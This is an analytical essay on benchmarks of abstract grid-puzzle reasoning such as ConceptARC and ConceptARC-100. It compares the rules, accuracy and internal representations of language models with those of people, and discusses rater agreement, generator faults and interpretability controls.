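In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) gave GPT-4 the ConceptARC tasks as text, with detailed instructions and a worked example. It solved 33% of them, while people solved 91% within three guesses. They also tested GPT-4V, which accepts images, on simpler puzzles. It sometimes described the right output but stated a wrong rule, which they counted as a success, and sometimes stated the right rule but described the wrong output, which they counted as a failure.

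### Right grids from text and images

Beger and colleagues asked each model for a rule and an output grid in the same reply, then measured the two separately. In the text version, each grid was a block of digits from 0 to 9, with each digit standing for a colour. The human data came from Moskvichev and colleagues' study, in which people saw images and filled in the output with an editing tool. The next table gives the percentage of correct grids on the first attempt, with the models at medium reasoning effort.

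| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| o4-mini | 70.8% | 77.7% | 8.1% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73.0% | – |

The models often misjudged the size of a grid in an image. Python helped o3 and o4-mini because they used it to run image-processing software. Claude's text score rises from 60.2% to 72.5% if grids in other layouts also count, so it partly reflects formatting. Some human errors were also slips, such as making the grid one row too large. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

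A model can also lose points because the output is laborious to write. When o3 received the puzzles as text and could use Python, it scored 80% on counting puzzles, whose outputs are often a single row or column, while people scored 61%. On puzzles about removing stray cells, where the solver has to reproduce the rest of the grid, it scored 46.7% and people scored 89%.

### Three classes of rule

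Members of the research team sorted the stated rules into three classes. A rule is incorrect if it does not fit the demonstrations. A rule that fits is correct and intended if it captures the idea the designers had in mind, and correct but unintended if it does not.

In one puzzle, a shape lies on top of a background pattern, and the output is the shape alone. A person wrote that the solution is the shape imposed on the background. o3's rule was instead to find the one colour missing from the top row and the left column, then crop the grid around it. This rule fits all the demonstrations, but it would fail if the shape touched the top or left edge. The raters classed it as correct but unintended.

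The next table shows the classes separately for right and wrong grids, with the models at medium effort and using Python. Each row adds to 100%, apart from rounding. "Unclassified" includes missing and unclear rules.

| Solver | Grid | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | Right | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| o3, text | Wrong | 9.4% | 52.1% | 35.9% | 2.6% |
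| Gemini, text | Right | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini, text | Wrong | 5.8% | 25.3% | 65.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude, text | Right | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Claude, text | Wrong | 29.6% | 20.8% | 36.1% | 13.4% |
| o3, images | Right | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0.0% |
| o3, images | Wrong | 27.6% | 18.2% | 45.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini, images | Right | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini, images | Wrong | 20.1% | 5.8% | 71.2% | 2.9% |
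| Claude, images | Right | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 3.0% |
| Claude, images | Wrong | 11.2% | 2.7% | 71.4% | 14.8% |
| People, images | Right | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| People, images | Wrong | – | – | – | 100.0% |

Among the human rules that the raters could classify, 91.1% were intended, 3.9% were unintended and 5.0% were incorrect. Gemini and Claude each got only about 30 grids right on images, so their percentages in those rows are rough.

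### Sorting shapes by colour code

One of Gemini's rules sorted shapes by the digits that stood for their colours, though the designers had meant these digits to be arbitrary labels. Such a rule can still fit the demonstrations. Suppose, for illustration, that the intended rule is to sort shapes from smallest to largest, and that in every demonstration the smallest shape is blue (1), the middle one red (2) and the largest green (3). Sorting by size and sorting by digit then give the same outputs. But if the test input has a small green shape and a large blue one, the two rules give different answers, and only sorting by size is right.

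Such coincidences are common when a puzzle uses few colours. In a puzzle about above and below, o3 had to tell a main colour from an outlying one. Its rule relied on the outlying colour having the higher digit, which was true in both demonstrations. If digits were assigned to the two colours at random, the same one would have the higher digit in both demonstrations half the time. A rule based on the digits would then give the right answer for about half of new test inputs.

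Beger and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 the original ARC puzzles with symbols in place of digits, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1. Its average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on these puzzles, and from 23% to 15% on a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. They suggest that training on ARC puzzles had made the model too dependent on the usual digits. The model may also find rows of punctuation harder to process for unrelated reasons. Reassigning the digits to different colours would be a cleaner test, because the model would still be reading digits.

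The digits explain only part of o3's unintended rules, because it used such rules almost as often for correct answers on images (19.3%) as on text (20.9%). With Python, it could have converted some images into numbers, but many of its other shortcuts don't need numbers. In one puzzle, the only plausible outputs were a cyan line along the top or down the right side. The orientation of the shapes determined which was correct, but a rule that ignored orientation could still be right about half the time.

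### When accuracy misleads

Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy may overstate a model's competence at abstract reasoning when tasks are presented as text and understate it when they are presented as images. The next table combines their figures for right and wrong grids, so each percentage is out of all 480 tasks. "Any fitting rule" includes intended and unintended rules.

| Model and input | Right grid | Intended rule | Any fitting rule |
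|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 76% | 57% | 86% |
| Gemini, text | 60% | 46% | 68% |
| Claude, text | 55% | 57% | 72% |
| o3, images | 29% | 40% | 59% |
| Gemini, images | 6% | 23% | 29% |
| Claude, images | 7% | 14% | 17% |

When given the tasks as images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. The raters found signs of misperception, such as wrong grid sizes or misplaced objects, in 49% of o3's image answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. This is consistent with GPT-5's difficulty with the photographs in VisRes Bench.

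On text tasks, accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule, but not how often Claude did. Claude stated the intended rule about as often as o3, although its grid accuracy was 21 percentage points lower. Ranking the two models by accuracy would therefore wrongly suggest that o3 was better at finding the intended rule.

The conclusion about text also depends on what counts as competence. o3's accuracy overstates its competence by 19 points if competence means finding the designers' rule, but understates it by 10 points if any rule that fits the demonstrations counts. Under the second definition, accuracy also understates the competence of Gemini and Claude.

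### Whether a stated rule is the rule a model used

A model could find an answer in one way and then describe a rule that happens to fit. The raters therefore checked whether each rule described the change the model had made to the grid. Excluding replies with missing or unclear parts, the rule did so in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of input.

This check is less strict than it sounds. On images, o3 stated the intended rule but produced a wrong grid on about a fifth of all tasks, yet the raters found a mismatch in fewer than 3% of the cases they judged. They must have accepted many grids that followed the rule only approximately, which is reasonable when a model misreads an image. A match between the rule and the grid also does not show that the model used the rule to find the answer. ConceptARC has been public since 2023, and *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège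 and colleagues, 2026) warns that recent models may have trained on it. A model that remembered an answer could have written a rule to fit it afterwards.

Some correct grids came with rules that did not fit the demonstrations. Counting only the rules the raters could classify, this was true of 6.3% of o3's correct grids on text and 5.0% of people's. The solver may have known more than the stated rule conveyed, or the test input may not have involved the part of the rule that was wrong.

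A solver that has really learned a rule should be able to use it in other ways. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested this on the original ARC puzzles by asking models to write the rule as a program, recognise valid examples, make a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced 84% to 89% of the ordinary output grids correctly, but no model passed all five tests on more than 58% of the puzzles. Models often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program.

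Passing all five tests is hard even for a reliable solver. One that passed each test 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Each test also began with a fresh prompt, so the model had to infer the rule again.

That matters because the same model often states different rules on different attempts. In a smaller experiment on text without Python, Beger and colleagues gave o3, Gemini and Claude 48 of the ConceptARC tasks three times each. For each model, the three rules fell into the same class on only 54% to 56% of the tasks. If two attempts contradict each other, then, the model may have inferred two different rules and described each accurately.

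A more direct test would change the input so that the stated rule and the intended rule give different outputs. If o3's stated rule is to find a colour missing from the top row and left column, a researcher could move the shape to the top or left edge and see whether o3 still extracts it. If it does, o3 was not relying on the stated rule, or at least not on that rule alone.

### Raters and missing human rules

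Classifying rules requires judgement. Raters agreed on 84.8% of classifications. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.70. These figures imply that raters would have agreed on about 49% of classifications by chance. The team discussed unclear cases until they reached a consensus. They found language models too unreliable to do the grading.

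A systematic preference among raters could create a gap between people and models, though random disagreement would not. People tend to write about shapes and objects, as the designers do, while models write more about cells and coordinates. Raters may also give a vague human rule the benefit of the doubt. A reader told to use "that shape" has to recognise the shape, while o3's rule specifies exactly how to find it, which makes it clear when the rule would fail. Hiding the source of each rule would help only a little, because raters could often guess it from the wording. Raters could instead apply each rule to new inputs and record how often it gives the right grid.

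The missing human rules are a larger problem. Moskvichev and colleagues asked people for a rule only after a correct answer, so we have no human rules for wrong grids to compare with the models'. Even for correct grids, 18.8% of the human responses have no classifiable rule. The human share of intended rules would be 92.8% if all of those people had the intended rule in mind, and 74.0% if none did. The lower figure is barely above o3's 72.7% on text and below Claude's 80.3%. The higher figure seems more likely, because people who solved a puzzle probably often understood it without explaining it well, but the data are not enough to confirm this.

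LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied people's wrong answers without asking for explanations. They started with a program that solves an ARC puzzle and had a language model suggest small changes to it. They kept a changed program only if it reproduced a person's wrong grid exactly. They found such a program for 49.1% of the wrong answers they analysed.

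Many of these programs were simpler than the correct ones. On one half of the puzzles, they were 19% shorter on average, compared with 5% for programs found by the same procedure to reproduce correct answers. In one example, the program picks the rightmost object instead of the least common one, which works for the first two demonstrations but not the third. About 21% of the reproduced answers matched rules that fit only some of the demonstrations, and 1.7% matched rules that fit all of them.

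The 1.7% is far below the figure for o3, which stated a fitting but unintended rule for 52.1% of its wrong grids on text. However, the puzzles differ, and LeGris and colleagues searched only near the correct program, so they could have missed more unusual rules. They also found that reasoning models, like people, oversimplify and adopt rules that fit only some demonstrations. If the difference is real, people err mainly by failing to check a rule against every demonstration, while o3 more often chooses the wrong rule from several that fit them all.

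### Unintended rules that work

A few demonstrations cannot rule out every alternative rule, so a solver that finds an unintended rule that fits them has made no logical error. Moskvichev and colleagues acknowledge that a few ConceptARC tasks have more than one reasonable answer and that a few others allow shortcuts, such as copying the input. Some I-RAVEN items also have two defensible answers.

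Some of Beger and colleagues' classifications are also debatable. For a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule changed magenta cells that touched a black area connected to the grid's border. They treat this rule as a substitute for the concept of containment. But a point is outside a closed shape exactly when a path leads from it to the grid's border without crossing the shape, so the rule seems close to a definition of the concept.

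Sorting by colour code is harder to defend, although the designers are partly responsible. The text prompt contains only digits and never mentions colours, so a model has no obvious reason to ignore the digits' numerical order. But o3's rule for the above-and-below puzzle refers to the "largest non-zero colour", so the model had apparently recognised that the digits stood for colours, perhaps from earlier training on ARC puzzles, and still ordered them by number.

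Designers can make unintended rules less likely to fit. *ARCANA* (2026) describes another set of grid puzzles, whose designers add or change demonstrations to exclude any alternative rule they notice. If several rules still fit, they accept only the one that seems most natural to people. That choice is defensible in a test of whether a solver generalises as people do, but harder to defend in a test of reasoning in general, because a solver with different experience may find a different rule natural.

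At least one person stated the intended rule for 476 of ConceptARC's 480 tasks, so nearly all the rules can be found. Across its four text settings, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the tasks, compared with 57% in the single setting shown above. So o3 can find many of the intended rules but does not state them consistently.

The models also produced the right grid more often when they stated the intended rule. With text and Python, o3's grid was right 96% of the time when it stated an intended rule and 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. The figures were 95% and 54% for Gemini, and 77% and 36% for Claude. Intended rules have some built-in advantage because the designers' rule determines which grid is right, and the unintended rules may come from harder puzzles. Still, there is a practical reason to prefer rules about objects and their positions when predicting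 the next output in these puzzles.

Three test inputs are not always enough to expose an unintended rule. In one puzzle, Claude had to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. It chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which often works because other shapes partly cover the bottom one. This rule fits the demonstrations and gives the right answer for all three test inputs, but it would fail if a higher shape were hollow or irregular enough to fill even less of its rectangle.

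## ConceptARC-100: many examples per rule and a look inside the models

A wrong rule that happens to work on three test inputs may fail on a fourth. In November 2026, Mondorf and colleagues released ConceptARC-100, which has 1,600 new puzzles on ConceptARC's 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test inputs, and is defined by a small program that can produce any number of examples of its rule. The researchers used the extra examples to check how consistently models apply a rule and to study how models represent rules internally.

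### How the generator builds a puzzle

Each program combines a layout that specifies what the input grid contains, a selector that picks out the objects or cells to change, and an action that changes them.

To make a puzzle about inside and outside, the generator might start with a layout that has a hollow yellow rectangle and several single red cells. It adds a selector for objects inside the rectangle and an action that turns them green. The generator can pair this selector only with a layout that has a container. The program then draws a scene, varying features such as the number and size of objects within set limits, and colours the red cells inside the rectangle green. The grids before and after the change make one example.

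The same layout and action make a puzzle about above and below if the selector picks objects above a reference object. The concept limits which combinations the generator may use. For inside and outside, the selector has to depend on containment, but the action can vary. For counting, the action has to display a count. Mondorf and colleagues call the first kind predicate concepts and the second kind action concepts, and ConceptARC has eight of each.

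The generator is also designed to make the rule clear from the demonstrations, which must differ in relevant properties, such as the shape or orientation of the objects. For some programs, the demonstrations must also include every configuration that appears in the tests.

### What the reviewers found

The researchers inspected every puzzle as they generated the dataset and adjusted the generator when they found faults. A research assistant then reviewed all 1,600 puzzles and rejected 6.2%, or about 99, because their examples did not follow one rule or their demonstrations left the rule ambiguous. The researchers corrected these puzzles. A second reviewer rejected only four. The paper reports that the two reviewers agreed on 98.03% of the unchanged puzzles, but four rejections would imply at least 99.7%, so the two figures probably count different things.

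The 6.2% were faults that remained after automatic checks and inspection by the designers, so a generator whose output nobody reviews could easily have as many. Such faults matter most when scores are high, because a difference between 95% and 98% may depend on which networks give the generator's answers to faulty items. They can also distort comparisons with people, because a network trained on thousands of items from the same generator can learn which of two fitting rules leads to the generator's answer, while a person seeing an item for the first time cannot.

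Automatic checks catch some faults in generated puzzles but miss others. The puzzle generator in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) replays every task exactly and requires each rule to behave differently from all the others on a fixed set of grids. This rules out inconsistent examples and duplicate rules, but a task's demonstrations can still fit a second rule. For *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026), a coding agent wrote programs for 609 ARC puzzles. The programs had to reproduce every official example and produce 1,000 new ones that passed verification. Human reviewers found that 19 of the 609 puzzles needed correction.

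A generator can be fully consistent and still unfair. Beger and colleagues describe an ARC puzzle with three-by-three grids, in which the position of a grey cell determines the colour of its row. An earlier generator extended the rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. This extension fits the demonstrations, but a solver has little reason to expect it. The accuracy of models' programs fell to roughly 3% when the researchers tested them on that generator's broader versions of the ARC puzzles.

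A generator could check for ambiguous puzzles by running its other programs on each puzzle's demonstrations. If another program reproduced all three demonstrations but gave a different answer to a test input, the puzzle would need another demonstration. Mondorf and colleagues already run programs on one another's grids to find duplicates, and found five pairs. But the ambiguity check would only cover rules that the generator can express, and would probably miss one like o3's rule about the missing colour.

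The reviewers also checked whether the puzzles express their intended concepts. For each puzzle, a reviewer who did not know the intended concept chose one of the 16 concepts or "Other", and this choice matched the intended concept for 96.75% of the puzzles. This is good evidence that people can recognise the concept in the examples, but a solver may still be able to find the answers without using the concept.

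### Why ten test inputs help

A solver that has inferred a wrong rule may still produce the right grid for some test inputs, but it becomes less likely to get them all right as the number of inputs grows.

| Share of inputs on which the wrong rule works | Right on all three | Right on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% |

Ten inputs therefore expose most coincidences, but not a rule that fails only rarely or a regularity that the program never breaks. If the rectangle in the example above is always yellow, a solver that recolours whatever is inside a yellow shape will pass every test, however many there are.

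Mondorf and colleagues tested eight reasoning models with publicly available weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, released in February 2026, solved 63.5% of the test inputs but solved all ten inputs for only 23.2% of the puzzles.

If Qwen had the same chance of success on every input, independently of the others, it would have solved all ten inputs for 0.635¹⁰ = 1.1% of the puzzles and none for 0.365¹⁰ = 0.004%. It actually solved none for 6.8%. Both extremes are far more common than independent errors would produce, so success clusters by puzzle, as expected if Qwen found the rule for some puzzles and not for others. But any other difference in difficulty between puzzles, such as the amount of grid to copy, would also cause clustering.

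Models show the same pattern on much easier questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote four versions of each of 136 elementary problems and estimated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if asked each version four times. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. If their answers were independent, all sixteen would be right 52% to 72% of the time, but the models did this on an estimated 80.5% to 92.4% of the problems.

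### Puzzles that a model partly solves

Qwen's scores also imply that it solved some but not all of the inputs for 70% of the puzzles. The fully solved puzzles account for 23.2 points of its 63.5% average, and the partly solved ones account for the other 40.3. Its accuracy on the partly solved puzzles was therefore 40.3 / 70.0, or about 58%.

Qwen may have inferred a rule that works only on some inputs, or it may have found the right rule and made mistakes writing out the grids. Each test input came in a separate prompt that repeated the demonstrations, so Qwen may also have inferred different rules on different attempts.

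Beger and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.4 on ARC puzzles suggest that a model can find the right rule once and still fail when it has to infer or apply it again. The model passed all five of their tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 in both. They then took 20 puzzles that it had passed and gave it ten new sets of test material for each. It failed at least one set for 15 of the 20. But the programs it had already written for these puzzles kept working, even on up to 10,000 new examples. Asking Qwen for one program per puzzle and running it on all ten inputs would test whether its rules also hold on ConceptARC-100 once they are written as programs.

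Faulty puzzles probably explain little of Qwen's inconsistency. In 68.9% of the puzzles, each of the ten inputs was solved by at least one model, though not always the same one. Qwen's 23.2% is harder to judge because Mondorf and colleagues report no human scores. A person who understood every rule but made mistakes on 5% of the grids would solve all ten inputs in only about 60% of the puzzles.

Qwen had scored 86.7% on the original ConceptARC. The researchers consider the new puzzles no harder and suspect that some models saw the old ones in training. Changes in format probably contributed to the drop too. For example, Qwen's accuracy on counting puzzles fell from 91.1% to 33.3%. The new counting puzzles draw the count over the input grid, while the originals usually show it separately.

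The researchers also trained a small network, VARC, from scratch on the demonstrations of all 1,600 puzzles. VARC learns one vector for each puzzle, called a task embedding, and answers using that vector instead of the demonstrations.

| Solver | Examples per puzzle | Test inputs solved | Puzzles with all ten solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3 | 63.5% | 23.2% |
| VARC | 3 | 17.6% | 2% |
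| VARC | 24 | 77.4% | 58.3% |

Three examples were evidently too few for VARC, which had no other experience of such puzzles. With 24, it outperformed every language model in the study, but those models had only three. The extra examples also came from the same programs as the tests, so VARC could have learned regularities of each program along with its rule, much as a network can on PGM's neutral split.

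### How models group the puzzles

To study the models' internal representations, Mondorf and colleagues gave them the three demonstrations and recorded the vector that each layer computed at the end of the third. They averaged each layer's vectors over eight sets of demonstrations for the same puzzle, which reduces the influence of particular grids.

They then asked whether puzzles with something in common have similar vectors. Let *hᵢ* be the vector for a reference puzzle, *hⱼ* the vector for a puzzle with the same label, and *hₖ* the vector for a puzzle with a different label. The separation score is the probability that

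*d*(*hᵢ*, *hⱼ*) < *d*(*hᵢ*, *hₖ*),

where *d* measures distance by the angle between two vectors. A score of 50% means that the label has no relation to the distances. The researchers calculated the score for four kinds of label, and did the same with VARC's task embeddings.

| Label | Qwen3.5-27B, layer 39 | VARC |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Concept | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout | 62.5% | 57.1% |
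| Selector | 57.7% | 54.8% |

In Qwen's early layers, puzzles group mainly by layout. In later layers, they group more by action, so puzzles about recolouring are close together even when one concerns containment and another height. Three other language models show a similar shift, and their action scores peak between 68% and 70%.

Puzzles with the same action may also look alike, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only pairs *j* and *k* with the same type of layout and similar grid sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells. They also balanced how often each action appeared. Under the strictest matching, Qwen's peak score fell only from 73.4% to 71.6%, while a list of visual features used in place of Qwen's vectors scored 60.0%. The visual features that the researchers measured therefore do not fully explain the action groups.

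Mondorf and colleagues conclude that the models form shared abstractions of operations. The evidence that the models abstract the operation is stronger than the evidence that they abstract the whole rule. A model can detect that something changed colour by comparing an input grid with its output, but to solve the puzzle it also has to work out which objects change. The selector specifies those objects, and the vectors barely group by selector.

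The models may still have this information despite the weak grouping. Qwen solved 58% of the inputs in puzzles about inside and outside, which would be difficult without representing what is inside. The information may have little effect on the overall distances between vectors. Or the model may work it out later, since the researchers recorded the vectors before it had received a test input or begun to reason. VARC's embeddings do contain finer distinctions. For example, within a group of puzzles about enlarging objects, those about objects inside a region are separate from those about objects outside one.

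### Whether the models use these groups

Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, like the link between WReN's rule predictions and its answers. VARC is a partial exception. Its embedding is its only information about which puzzle it is solving, so its answers must depend on the embedding. However, they don't necessarily depend on the features that make the embeddings group by action.

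*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), a study of word relations, gives a concrete reason for caution. The researchers made two rankings of the attention heads in four language models. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between positions in a text. One ranking was based on how well a head's output grouped prompts by relation, such as "opposite of", across languages and question formats, and the other on how much the head affected the answer. To measure that effect, the researchers broke the pattern in a prompt by replacing "hot → cold, big → small" with "house → cold, eagle → small". They then copied in one head's output from intact prompts and checked whether the model became more likely to complete "clean" with "dirty".

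The two rankings shared none of their top five heads in any model, and at most four of their top 20. So the heads that best grouped prompts by relation were mostly not the ones that drove the answers. But when a prompt mixed two relations, adding the grouping heads' output for one relation made the model more likely to follow that relation.

Other interventions have connected an abstract representation to a model's answers. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B sequences of arbitrary words that followed the pattern ABA or ABB. When they copied the outputs of certain attention heads from a prompt with one pattern into a prompt with the other, the model's answer shifted towards the word that the copied pattern required. The model also needed these heads to answer correctly. Disabling them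 quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, while disabling other heads in the same layers had that effect only when almost all were gone.

Good controls are essential because almost any disturbance can change a model's accuracy. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied a reasoning model on block-stacking problems in which unrelated words replaced the names of the actions. They took the model's representations of the actions from late in successful solutions and inserted them early in new attempts. This improved accuracy, but so did inserting random vectors in the early layers, perhaps by weakening the usual meanings of the replacement words. When the researchers subtracted the representations, accuracy fell by 2.9 points more than when they subtracted mismatched ones.

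ConceptARC-100 suits this experiment because its generator can change one part of a rule without changing the rest. Researchers could make pairs of puzzles with the same layout and selector, where one rule recolours the objects inside a rectangle and the other removes them. The average difference between the two sets of vectors would estimate the direction that separates recolouring from removal. Researchers could then add this difference while a model works on a new recolouring puzzle, and add random vectors of the same length instead as a control.

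If the model then removed exactly the objects inside the rectangle and left everything else in place, that would be strong evidence that it uses the representation of the operation and combines it with a separate representation of which objects to change. A garbled grid would suggest only that the vector had disrupted the model. If the model's answer did not change, the result would be harder to interpret, because a reasoning model in this study could write up to about 49,000 tokens of reasoning after the demonstrations and could work out the operation again from the original grids.
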